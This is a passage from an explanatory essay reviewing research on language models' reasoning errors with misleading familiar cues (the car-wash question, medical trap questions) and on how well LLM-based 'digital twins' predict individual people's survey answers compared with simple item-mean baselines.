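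Doctors make this kind of mistake too. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 papers, and all but one described some link between unusual presentations and diagnostic errors. In a study of more than 430,000 Americans with heart attacks, for example, those without chest pain were less likely to be correctly diagnosed on admission. Chen and colleagues did not have doctors diagnose their pairs, so their results cannot show whether a doctor would have avoided the traps.

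### Questions designed to mislead

An earlier medical test did include doctors. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that combine a familiar cue with a fact that makes the familiar answer wrong. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which in exam questions usually leads to a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. On a question about blood pressure in an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

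Five physicians averaged 66%, while the four best models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 48% and 52%. Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and found that the models' answers agreed with each other far more often than their accuracy justified, so repeating a question is a poor way to catch this kind of error. Just over half the questions offered the option of gathering more information, so some of the errors were of a different kind, in which the model answered too soon. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, later found premature answering in five newer models.

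The 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong were not especially hard for the best model, DeepSeek-R1. It was right 51% of the time on them, almost exactly its overall score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such questions would hardly ever come up in practice. The scores show that a model can fail in this way, but give little indication of how often its ordinary users will see it happen.

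The same weakness shows up in everyday questions. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built 500 two-option scenarios that similarly use common word associations as lures towards the wrong option. They had GPT write the scenarios and Claude proofread them, then removed weak or ambiguous ones by hand. In one scenario, the payroll department only scans receipts, while a toll agency requires the original for a refund. The user should give payroll a copy, but a model recommended handing over the original.

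Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of the scenarios wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning mode off, 36.4%. Random guessing would get 50% wrong. The exact ranking is not very informative because GPT and Claude helped produce the questions, but the tenfold difference in error rates suggests that the error is largely avoidable.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested newer models on 1,145 harder questions, each of which asks for a plan that cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to give a plan in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 8.8%. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had already failed, so models make such mistakes less often in ordinary use than these figures suggest. Models also sometimes pointed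 out the problem and then produced the plan anyway, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on 13.5% of the questions and GLM-5.1 on 44.0%.

### Why a decisive fact may not decide the answer

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who ran the cipher experiment with o1, proposed an explanation in 2023. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting probable text, so they expected models to do worse whenever the right answer is improbable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. More recent models still show traces of this. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that accuracy on famous probability puzzles fell by more than 20% on average when the puzzles were disguised. One puzzle was a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant may switch doors after the host has opened one. The standard advice is to switch, and several models recommended it even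 though staying was correct in this version.

Hu and colleagues put a similar idea into mathematical form. Suppose each possible answer starts with a weight that reflects how often the pattern behind it occurs in the training data, and the details of the prompt can multiply or divide that weight by at most $B$. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{familiar answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{B^2} \times \frac{\text{training weight of the familiar pattern}}{\text{training weight of the correct pattern}}$$

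If $B$ is 3, the model will follow a familiar pattern with more than nine times the training weight, whatever the prompt contains. This is a simplified version of their result, and it does not specify how large $B$ is in a real model. The relevant frequency also cannot be just how famous someone is, because in another part of their test, where models had to decide which of two scientists fitted a description, they made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

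The most precise measurements come from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*. They used seven open models, whose exact probabilities they could read, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance $d$ they calculated a score, the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability of "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. A model that understood the problem would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. What they found instead was approximately

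$$\text{score}_{\text{car wash}}(d) \;\approx\; \text{score}_{\text{coffee shop}}(d) + \text{a constant negative shift}$$

The need for a car made driving more attractive by a roughly fixed amount, and distance still affected the answer as it did for trips to a coffee shop. The shift divided the odds of "walk" by about 7 to about 24,000, depending on the model. Six of the seven models preferred walking short distances strongly enough to outweigh this shift, so they recommended walking up to a distance that ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres across models. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly because it had only a weak preference for walking. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was 0.9, which means a 71% chance of "walk" if "walk" and "drive" are the only two answers. A shift of −2.5 lowers that chance to about 17%.

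This is the wrong way to treat a broken leg, which should settle the matter however keen the man is on films. It also means that a model can pass a trap question without having understood it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 everyday scenarios in two versions, one in which a hidden constraint applies and one in which a tiny edit removes it, such as changing a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. They measured

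$$\text{selectivity} = P(\text{constrained choice} \mid \text{constraint applies}) - P(\text{constrained choice} \mid \text{constraint removed})$$

Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice every time the constraint applied, but it also made that choice 18% of the time when the constraint was gone, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4's figures were 92% and 31%, for a selectivity of 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, which is slightly inflated because the scenarios were selected partly based on their agreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to match them. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Training a model only to avoid traps might therefore lead it to see exceptions in ordinary cases.

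### What reduces the error

Reasoning for longer helps some models. In Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists, more reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but it barely helped GPT-5.2 and made Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly worse. Including both scientists' profiles in the prompt worked better, and six of the eight model settings then made no errors. When Claude was given only the names at the lower reasoning setting, 61% of its errors involved facts about the two scientists that it could state correctly when asked separately. The profiles apparently helped Claude use facts it had already learned, as well as filling gaps in its knowledge.

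Prompts that tell a model how to reason are less dependable. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on ordinary trap questions by nine percentage points without making it better at telling when a constraint applied. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials with one set of step-by-step instructions. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it succeeded in at most 6 of 20 trials.

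Chen and colleagues had more success with a system that checks the evidence in a fixed order. Their ECR-Agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, proposes up to five diagnoses and separately lists the facts of the case without reference to any of them. It then searches the medical literature for findings that would distinguish the candidates. For each disease it also considers what else the patient should have if that disease were the right one, and rereads the case to look for it. Each candidate disease $d$ gets a score:

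$$S(d) = w_m \times \text{matches} \;-\; w_c \times \text{conflicts} \;-\; w_s \times \text{expected findings that are missing}$$

The $w$ terms are weights that Chen and colleagues set. Before the test, the system had also worked through up to 853 training cases from the same dataset, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, and stored what it learned. It uses the scores, the first impressions and similar stored cases to make the final diagnosis.

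Qwen3-32B's trap rate fell from 43.46% to 33.75%, and its baseline accuracy rose from 40.25% to 69.49%. The fall in the trap rate overstates the gain, because the model sometimes replaced the repeated diagnosis with another wrong one. Of the traps whose controls it had solved, Qwen3-32B solved 29% on its own, 36% with the structured checking and 35% once it also had the stored cases. The stored cases made the system much better at diagnosis in general but no better at changing its diagnosis when the evidence changed. The full system got both cases right in only 24% of pairs. Two other systems, in which several copies of Qwen3-32B discuss a case, got both right less often than a single copy did, perhaps because copies of one model tend to reach the same initial diagnosis.

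Searching for information helps with rare diseases, but it works less well here because a search tool treats two descriptions that differ in one detail as nearly identical and fetches the same documents for both. Adewuyi and colleagues had a model extract each clinical detail, check whether the fetched documents covered it, and search again for any they had missed. Together with instructions to account for every detail, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate on the changed cases from 25.8% to 20.3%, a difference of about ten pairs.

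The lodger can use the researchers' method by asking her question again in a new conversation, without mentioning that her landlord lives in the flat. If the model gives the same notice period, that fact probably didn't affect its answer. A different answer would suggest that it did, though she would still have to check that the new answer is right.

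## How to tell whether a prediction is about this person

The lodger's check compares an answer made with access to a fact to one made without it. Predictions about a person need a similar comparison, because a model can score very well just by predicting what most people would say.

### A score of 95 without knowing anybody

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev rate how much they would enjoy a surprise party from 0 to 100, and their answers are 60, 70, 70 and 80. A rule that predicts 70 for everyone is off by 10 points for Ana and Dev and exactly right for Ben and Cleo. Its average error is 5, so it scores 95 if accuracy is defined as 100 minus the average error. But it doesn't help someone decide whether to throw the party for Ana or for Dev.

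The table compares this rule with three other sets of predictions for the same four people.

| Predictions for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev | Accuracy | Correlation with their answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 95 | undefined, as the predictions never vary |
| 70, 60, 80, 70 | 90 | 0 |
| 68, 70, 70, 72 | 96 | 1 |
| 60, 70, 70, 80 | 100 | 1 |

The predictions 70, 60, 80, 70 are the right four numbers assigned to the wrong people, and they are less accurate than predicting 70 for everybody. The predictions 68, 70, 70, 72 put the four people in the right order, which requires real knowledge of them, but they are only one point more accurate than predicting 70 for everybody.

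A correlation can mislead too, if it is computed across questions instead of across people. Suppose all four would rate a dental appointment at around 10. Predicting 70 for the party and 10 for the appointment for everyone then matches the pattern of each person's answers almost perfectly, again without any knowledge of the person.

### The parts of an answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate what a model knows about people in general from what it knows about one of them. They call each question an item and split a person's answer into parts. For person $p$, item $i$ and occasion $t$,

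$$\text{answer}_{pit} = \underbrace{m_i}_{\text{item mean}} + \underbrace{a_p + b_{pi} + e_{pit}}_{\text{deviation}}$$

The item mean $m_i$ is the average human answer to the question, and the deviation is the difference between this person's answer and that average. The deviation has three parts:

- The person signal $a_p$ is the stable part of someone's average deviation across all questions. Some people give higher ratings than others to nearly everything.
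- The person-by-item signal $b_{pi}$ is the stable part that is particular to one question. Somebody may love concerts and dread parties.
- The noise $e_{pit}$ is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

Ana's answer was 60 and the item mean is 70, so her deviation is −10. If she usually rates things 2 points lower than other people, $a_p$ is −2. If she would also average 61 on this question after answering it many times, $b_{pi}$ is −7 and $e_{pit}$ is −1. The retired teacher who would hate a surprise party differs from her neighbour mostly in $b_{pi}$.

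Predictions can match human answers at three levels. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each question to match the average answer, which is enough for a company that wants to estimate total demand. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions to have the same spread as the answers, which lets a pollster estimate how many people hold an extreme view. Individual fidelity requires each person's predicted deviation from the average to match their actual deviation, and only this level helps a family plan a party.

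To check whether a score measures knowledge of individuals, researchers can randomly reassign each question's predictions among the participants. The average and spread stay the same, but any match between a prediction and its person is accidental. If the score hardly falls, it was not measuring knowledge of individuals.

Ahn and colleagues use a score that depends on that match. They subtract the human item mean from every answer and every prediction, and take the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations:

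$$R^2 = \text{Corr}^2(\text{answer} - \text{item mean},\ \text{prediction} - \text{item mean})$$

This is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions explain. It can reach 100% even if the predicted deviations are all too small, as with predictions of 68, 70, 70 and 72. A rule that predicts the item mean for everyone explains none of the variance.

### Four datasets

Ahn and colleagues applied this score to predictions from four public datasets, using the models that the original researchers had chosen or trained. One dataset is Twin-2K-500 (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Database Report*). In early 2025, 2,058 Americans spent nearly two and a half hours each answering 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and then answered 88 of them again. The other datasets are 19 later studies with people from the same pool,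 a 2016 American election survey, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments.

An item-mean baseline predicted each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question, so it used no information about the person.

| Dataset | Model | Variance in deviations explained (%) | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 10.8 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
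| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| 19 later studies | GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| SocSci210 | Socrates, trained on behavioural experiments | 1.8 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The baseline was more accurate on all four datasets. Accuracy definitions differ between datasets, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

The description of the person had a real but small effect on the models' predictions. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled GPT-4.1's predictions among the participants of each of the later studies, the explained variance fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% in 10,000 shuffles. The model did worse than the baseline partly because its averages were off by 8.6 points on the 100-point scale for a typical question, while the baseline's averages came from people who had answered the same question. A model that does worse than the baseline is therefore a worse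 choice than the average, but its predictions may still contain information about individuals.

Few researchers have compared predictions about individuals with an item-mean baseline, which uses the average answer to each question as the prediction for everyone. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers about using language models in place of human participants. Of the 52 that supported the practice and reported experiments, 35 tested nothing beyond item-mean fidelity, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each person's own answers to several questions. The criteria were strict, since a study with only one answer per person could not count as a test of individual fidelity. None of the six used an item-mean baseline, and leaving it out can change a conclusion. Toubia and colleagues reported promising results when they compared their digital twins with retest accuracy, meaning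 how well people reproduce their own earlier answers. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy and the item-mean baseline reached 92.6%.

### How much of a person is predictable

A model that explains 5% of the variance in people's deviations may be a bad model, or people may be so changeable that nothing could do much better. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 make it possible to tell. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of them, which participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. Someone's two answers to a question share the stable part of the deviation but not the noise, so once the item means are out of the way,

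$$\text{Corr}(\text{first answer}, \text{second answer}) = \frac{\text{stable variance}}{\text{stable variance} + \text{noise variance}} = 0.612$$

About 61.2% of the variance in deviations was therefore stable, and 38.8% was noise. No predictor can anticipate noise, so the most any predictor could explain is 61.2%, the test-retest ceiling. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3%, about an eleventh of that ceiling, so most of what it missed was stable differences between people.

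The ceiling applies only to these questions and to a gap of about a month. Some participants may have remembered and repeated their first answers, which would make people look more stable than they are. Opinions presumably drift further over several years.

Of the 61.2 points of stable variance, 54.8 were person-by-item signal and only 6.4 were person signal. General traits, such as a tendency to agree with everything, therefore explain little of why people's answers differ. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal.

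That 58% is close to what we should expect, because an earlier answer also contains noise. With 54.8 points of question-specific signal and 37.5 points of question-specific noise, an earlier answer should recover about 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%. The 58% confirms that the signal exists, but it is an unfair standard for a model that has never seen the person answer the question.

The participants' records contained some of the signal that the language model missed. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard linear formula that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise, to the records from which the model's descriptions came. It explained 15.4% of the variance in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the language model, and 9.0% in the 19 later studies, about twice as much. The regression had an advantage because it could learn, for each question, how other participants'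 records relate to their answers. It still left about 46 percentage points of stable variance in Twin-2K-500 unexplained. The records may lack that information, or contain it in a form that a linear formula cannot use.

The model's success depended heavily on the subject of the question. On ten questions about the participants' own support for various policies, the person-by-item signal it recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions from experiments about judgement and decision-making, the figure was 0.4%, although people's answers contained almost as much stable signal. Knowing someone's party and ideology helps a good deal in predicting her views on taxes, but very little in predicting how she judges a risky operation that happened to succeed.

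### Longer descriptions, other models and more training

With no description of the person, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance in the 19 later studies. Demographic facts raised this to 2.19%, and the full record of hundreds of earlier answers raised it to 4.44%. The longer record added even less for the person-by-item signal. Demographics alone recovered 3.1 points, and adding participants' other answers about their personality, reasoning and preferences raised this to only 4.3.

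Changing the model did not help either. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.2% and 3.4%, less than the older GPT-4.1 did. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026, but switching to newer models had clearly not been solving the problem. In Twin-2K-500, the best variation in prompt, format or model explained 6.2%.

Fine-tuning on human answers can teach a model that people differ without teaching it which people differ in which direction. After one team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions in the later studies rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, which would have made a chart of them look much more human. But its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 points to 1.7, and its averages moved further from the human ones. In Twin-2K-500, a light fine-tuning of GPT-4.1-mini reduced the recovery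 from 5.7 points to 0.5. These were only two attempts, and neither was designed to maximise this score, so they do not show what more careful training could achieve.

### What the 85% means

The best-known result in favour of such predictions comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, on topics ranging from their childhood to their politics. Park and colleagues then put each transcript in GPT-4o's prompt and asked it to predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They call each combination of model and transcript an agent. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

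The agents chose the same option as the participant 68.85% of the time. Participants repeated their own earlier choice 81.25% of the time. The published figure is one divided by the other:

$$\frac{68.85\%}{81.25\%} \approx 0.85$$

So the 85% is a score of 0.85 on this scale, not the share of answers the agents got right. Random guessing would be right 27% of the time, which scores 0.33 rather than zero. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the interviews added 0.14. Papers still cite the 85% without this context, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation of how Canadians would judge their government's AI strategy.

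Park and colleagues also reported correlations of 0.78 for personality and 0.66 for economic games, in which participants decide how much real money to keep, share or invest. They calculated both across questions, by correlating each person's five predicted scores with the five actual ones and then averaging the results over everybody. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, and most games have a typical amount that people give, so predicting the typical pattern for everybody would already do well.

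A 2026 revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, is much more informative. It repeats the predictions with Claude Opus 5.5 and also reports correlations across people, which show whether the people predicted to score higher actually do.

| Interview agents with Claude Opus 5.5 | Correlation within each person | Correlation across people | Participants' own retest, across people |
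|---|---|---|---|
| Five personality traits | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Five economic games | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

On the within-person measure, agents with only demographic information reached 0.73 for personality and 0.56 for the games. A two-hour interview appeared to make predictions for the games worse by that measure, but it raised the correlation across people from 0.04 to 0.11, a small gain from a very low base.

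On the survey questions, though, the revision gives good evidence that the predictions are about the person. On the 150 questions it scores, the interview agents were right 69.4% of the time, and agents that also had the person's other survey answers were right 72.8% of the time. Participants who retook the survey matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A conventional classifier trained on other participants' answers and given only five demographic facts about each person was right 62.1% of the time. The interview agents closed about 42% of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the retest, and the agents with the additional survey answers closed about 61%.

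Park and colleagues also asked agents for the probability of each possible answer. They compared these forecasts with a rule that always gives the sample's own distribution of answers, the multiple-choice counterpart of the item-mean baseline. They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what people chose. The demographic agents improved on the rule by only 3%, the interview agents by 21%, and the agents with interviews and survey answers by 28%.

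The questions here are very different from Ahn's, which may explain why the results seem inconsistent. The General Social Survey and the interviews both covered religion, work, health and politics. When Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts, it found the person's answer stated for 10.5% of the survey questions, and stated or implied for 41.4%. One participant had said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which answers a question about whether they have a supervisor at work. For the economic games, Claude found no stated answers, and it found a basis for inferring the answer in only 5.5% of cases. The same model with the same interviews did well on one set of questions and badly on the other, so the difference cannot be due to the model's general ability.

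The overlap does not explain the whole difference, because the interview agents were still 5 points more accurate than the demographic agents on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. But the result fits Ahn's finding about policy questions. A description helps with the questions it is relevant to, and a long description helps partly because it is relevant to more of them.

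### Lives that nobody could predict

Researchers can measure a ceiling for survey answers by asking the same question twice, but they can't do this with an event such as an eviction. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict what would happen to particular families. The teams had data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000, including nearly 13,000 variables from surveys between the child's birth and age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted.

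The organisers held back some of the families' outcomes and scored the predictions against them:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the prediction}}{\text{sum of squared errors when predicting the average for everybody}}$$

This measure already includes a baseline, because a score of zero means the predictions were no better than guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Sophisticated machine learning did only slightly better than a simple regression with four predictors. The teams' errors depended far more on which family they were predicting than on which method they used.

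This suggests that the methods were not the main problem, but it does not show that the outcomes were unpredictable in principle. The surveys stopped six years before the outcomes, so they missed whatever happened to the families in between. An illness or a lost job when the child is 13 works like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues followed up the Challenge by interviewing 40 of the families at length. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

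The Challenge took place before modern language models. A current model might extract somewhat more from the same records, as Claude Opus 5.5 extracted more from Park's interviews than GPT-4o had, but it could not extract an event that nobody had recorded.

### Is the comparison fair?

A squared correlation makes modest knowledge look tiny. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3% of explained variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.23, and the ceiling of 61.2% to one of 0.78. On that scale the model reached 29% of the maximum instead of 9%. Neither figure is wrong, but a decision between two people gives a better feeling for what they mean. If deviations follow a bell curve, then the chance of correctly picking which of two people will give the higher answer is

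$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. This gives about 57% for the model, 71% for people's own earlier answers and 79% for a predictor at the ceiling, while a coin toss gives 50%. An advantage of 7 points over a coin could be worth money to a company that sends out a million offers. It would be little comfort to Ana or Dev.

Subtracting the average human answer to each question from the predictions also penalizes the model for misjudging that average. When Ahn and colleagues instead subtracted the model's own average for each question, the variance GPT-4.1 explained in the 19 later studies rose from 4.4% to 5.7%. This is a fairer measure of whether the model can tell people apart, and it leads to the same conclusion.

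A more serious objection is that the item-mean baseline needs human answers, and people often turn to a model because they have none. Some researchers leave such baselines out for this reason. In the 19 later studies, GPT-4.1's averages correlated at 0.77 with the human averages, without using any human answers to those questions. A company choosing between ten advertisements could find such averages useful even if the model had no information about any particular customer.

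The baseline does not need many answers, however. If individual answers have variance $\sigma^2$, then using the average of $n$ other people's answers to predict one more person gives an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Using the average answer of 20 people makes the typical error only about 2.5% larger than using the exact average. So anyone who can ask 20 comparable people the same question can check whether a model predicts better than their average.

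Learning how people differ takes more data than learning their average. Park and colleagues trained a classifier on the participants' other survey answers, and it needed about 200 people's answers to each new question to match the agents built from interviews. With only 25 people's answers, it was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the agents. A model with a good interview therefore has an advantage when few other people have answered the question.

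For some questions, there are no comparable people. Only one person at a time can decide whether a particular country goes to war, so nobody can average the answers of 20 others in the same position. A prediction about that person may still be right, but without that average it is much harder to tell whether the prediction reflects the individual or what almost any leader would do.

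## Digital twins of ordinary people and the ways they go wrong

Predictions about ordinary people are easier to check than predictions about heads of state, because researchers can ask hundreds of people the same question and compare each answer with the prediction for that person. The largest such check of digital twins is the set of 19 studies that Ahn and colleagues reanalysed. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports the original results.

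### Building a twin

Each twin begins as a text file of one participant's answers to the 500 questions of Twin-2K-500. The file is about 128,000 characters long, or roughly 20,000 words. Of the questions, 279 come from personality tests, 85 test mental abilities, 48 come from classic experiments on judgement, 40 come from a study of prices, 34 measure economic preferences, and 14 ask for demographic facts such as age, income, religion and political party.

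To get a twin's answers, the researchers put this file and a new survey in GPT-4.1's prompt, and the model fills in the survey for that participant. A program checks for missing or out-of-range answers and repeats the request if it finds any. The model's weights are the same for every twin, so apart from some randomness in the output, the twins differ only because of the text in their prompts.

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited the people the twins were modeled on to take new surveys, and 1,784 of them did. The 23 co-authors designed the studies around their own interests, including hiring algorithms, online privacy and luxury goods. Before collecting the data, they registered 164 outcomes on which to compare people with their twins.

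| Information in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9 | 0.001 |
| The survey only | 73.4 | 0.080 |
| The survey and 14 demographic facts | 74.6 | 0.145 |
| The survey and the full record | 74.8 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 100 minus the average error, as a percentage of the scale. Random answers score 62.9% because two points on a scale are usually not far apart. The twins score 11.9 points higher, but GPT-4.1 gets 10.5 of those points with no information about the person. Demographic facts add 1.2 points. The other 486 answers, which took participants most of two and a half hours to give, add 0.2 points, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

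The full record does more to improve the correlation across people, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. In the clearest example, a question about how little control participants felt they had, the full record helped the model rank people better but brought it little closer to their exact answers. The correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

An average correlation of 0.197 is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues tried other set-ups, and the best reached 0.232 by removing most of the randomness from GPT-4.1's output. A summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well as the record itself.

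### Worth 180 participants

The most favourable result for the twins comes from a comparison with XGBoost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. Peng and colleagues trained it separately for each outcome, using some participants' records and new answers to predict the answers of the rest. XGBoost needed new answers from about 180 participants to match the correlation that the twins achieved without any. Twins could therefore save researchers a good deal of money on questions that nobody has asked yet.

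The saving is smaller if the aim is to get close to each person's exact answer, since XGBoost matched the twins' accuracy with about 75 participants. Even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. A better method might get more out of the records, but 500 answers about personality, ability and preferences seem to be of only limited help in predicting how someone will respond to a new question.

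### Errors about groups and errors about individuals

Suppose that digital twins of a town's residents overestimate everyone's enthusiasm for a new tram line by 10 points. A survey of a few dozen residents would reveal this group-level error, and subtracting 10 from every prediction would correct it. If the twins instead predict the most enthusiasm for the wrong residents, the error is about individuals, and subtracting the same number from every prediction would not correct it.

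Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried this kind of correction on twins' answers to a personality test. They used real answers from some participants to adjust the twins' average on each question. This almost eliminated the differences in average trait scores but had little effect on how well the twins' answers to single questions matched those of individual people.

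Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in their twins' answers, and it matters for each of them which kind of error it is.

### Too little variety

For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the participants' answers. Peng and colleagues explain this by treating the model's usual answer as a starting guess, which the personal record moves in roughly the right direction but not far enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the model's answer without personal information and 0.252 away from the person's own answer.

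Under-dispersion is a serious fault for anyone who wants to know how many people hold an extreme view. For predicting one person, however, the twins vary too much. A forecaster who knows little about somebody should stay close to the average. Suppose that the twins' averages are right, that their answers have $s$ times the spread of the human answers, and that they correlate with those answers at $r$. Then

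$$\frac{\text{squared error of the twins}}{\text{squared error of the item mean}} = 1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

GPT-4.1's predictions in these studies had about 63% of the human spread. With a correlation of 0.2, their mean squared error is about 1.14 times the error from predicting the item mean for everybody. If the twins varied as much as real people and the correlation stayed at 0.2, this ratio would rise to 1.6. It is lowest, at 0.96, when the twins have a fifth of the human spread.

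Under-dispersion is therefore an error about the group, and forcing more variety into the answers can make predictions about individuals worse. When Zhang and Ma adjusted twins' answers to follow the human distribution, the correlation with individual people's answers consistently fell.

### Stereotypes

Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, a press summary of Peng and colleagues' study, explains stereotyping as answering like an average woman instead of an individual woman. The study's main evidence of stereotyping is that twins given the full record answered more like twins given only demographics (0.132 apart on average) than like the participants (0.252 apart).

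This evidence is weaker than it looks because both sets of predictions come from the same model and use the same 14 facts, so they would be similar in any case. XGBoost also gained very little accuracy from the rest of the record, even though it learned from these participants' actual answers. Missing information in the records may therefore explain the language model's small gain as much as any habit of the model does.

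A study of fees and surcharges gives more direct evidence. Liberal participants supported price regulation more than conservative ones did, and the twins reproduced this difference but exaggerated the liberals' support. This overstates the gap between the two groups, and it also gives the wrong answer for an individual liberal who dislikes regulation.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, found similar exaggerations when they gave four models profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life. The models gave too much weight to education, unemployment and poor health, and too little to income and how free people felt. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to the models' training texts, in which education, for example, is a familiar sign of success whether or not it makes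 people more satisfied. Another possible cause, according to Zhang and Ma, is that models may infer details missing from the prompt, such as that a 65-year-old has retired or is in poor health.

### The politics of invented people

Model-written descriptions of people can also change a model's political predictions. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began with 1,000 imaginary people per American state, drawn from census data on age, sex and race. Language models then added details in stages, first choosing incomes and occupations from fixed lists, then making up political views and hobbies, and in the least constrained version writing whole descriptions.

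Li and colleagues then asked models how these people would vote. When Llama 3.1 70B simulated the 2024 presidential election, the bare census descriptions came closest to the real result. The more of a description a model had written, the further the vote shifted to the left, until the Democrats won every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although those results were presumably in the training data. Outside politics, people with longer descriptions were also more likely to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*, and an expensive green car to a cheap one that was worse for the environment.

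One likely cause is that the models wrote flattering descriptions. The more freedom the models had, the more positive the tone became, and a model may associate cheerful, thoughtful people with progressive opinions.

DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a summary from the Columbia University laboratory behind this research, lists the shift among its findings about digital twins. But the voters in this experiment were fictional, whereas a twin's file contains a real person's answers. Peng and colleagues' twins had a milder and less consistent bias. They were more favourable than the participants to regulating surcharges and more willing to pay taxes for better health care. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising, which doesn't fit a consistent left-wing bias. These are errors in averages, so they could be detected with a modest sample of real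 answers.

### Twins that are too rational

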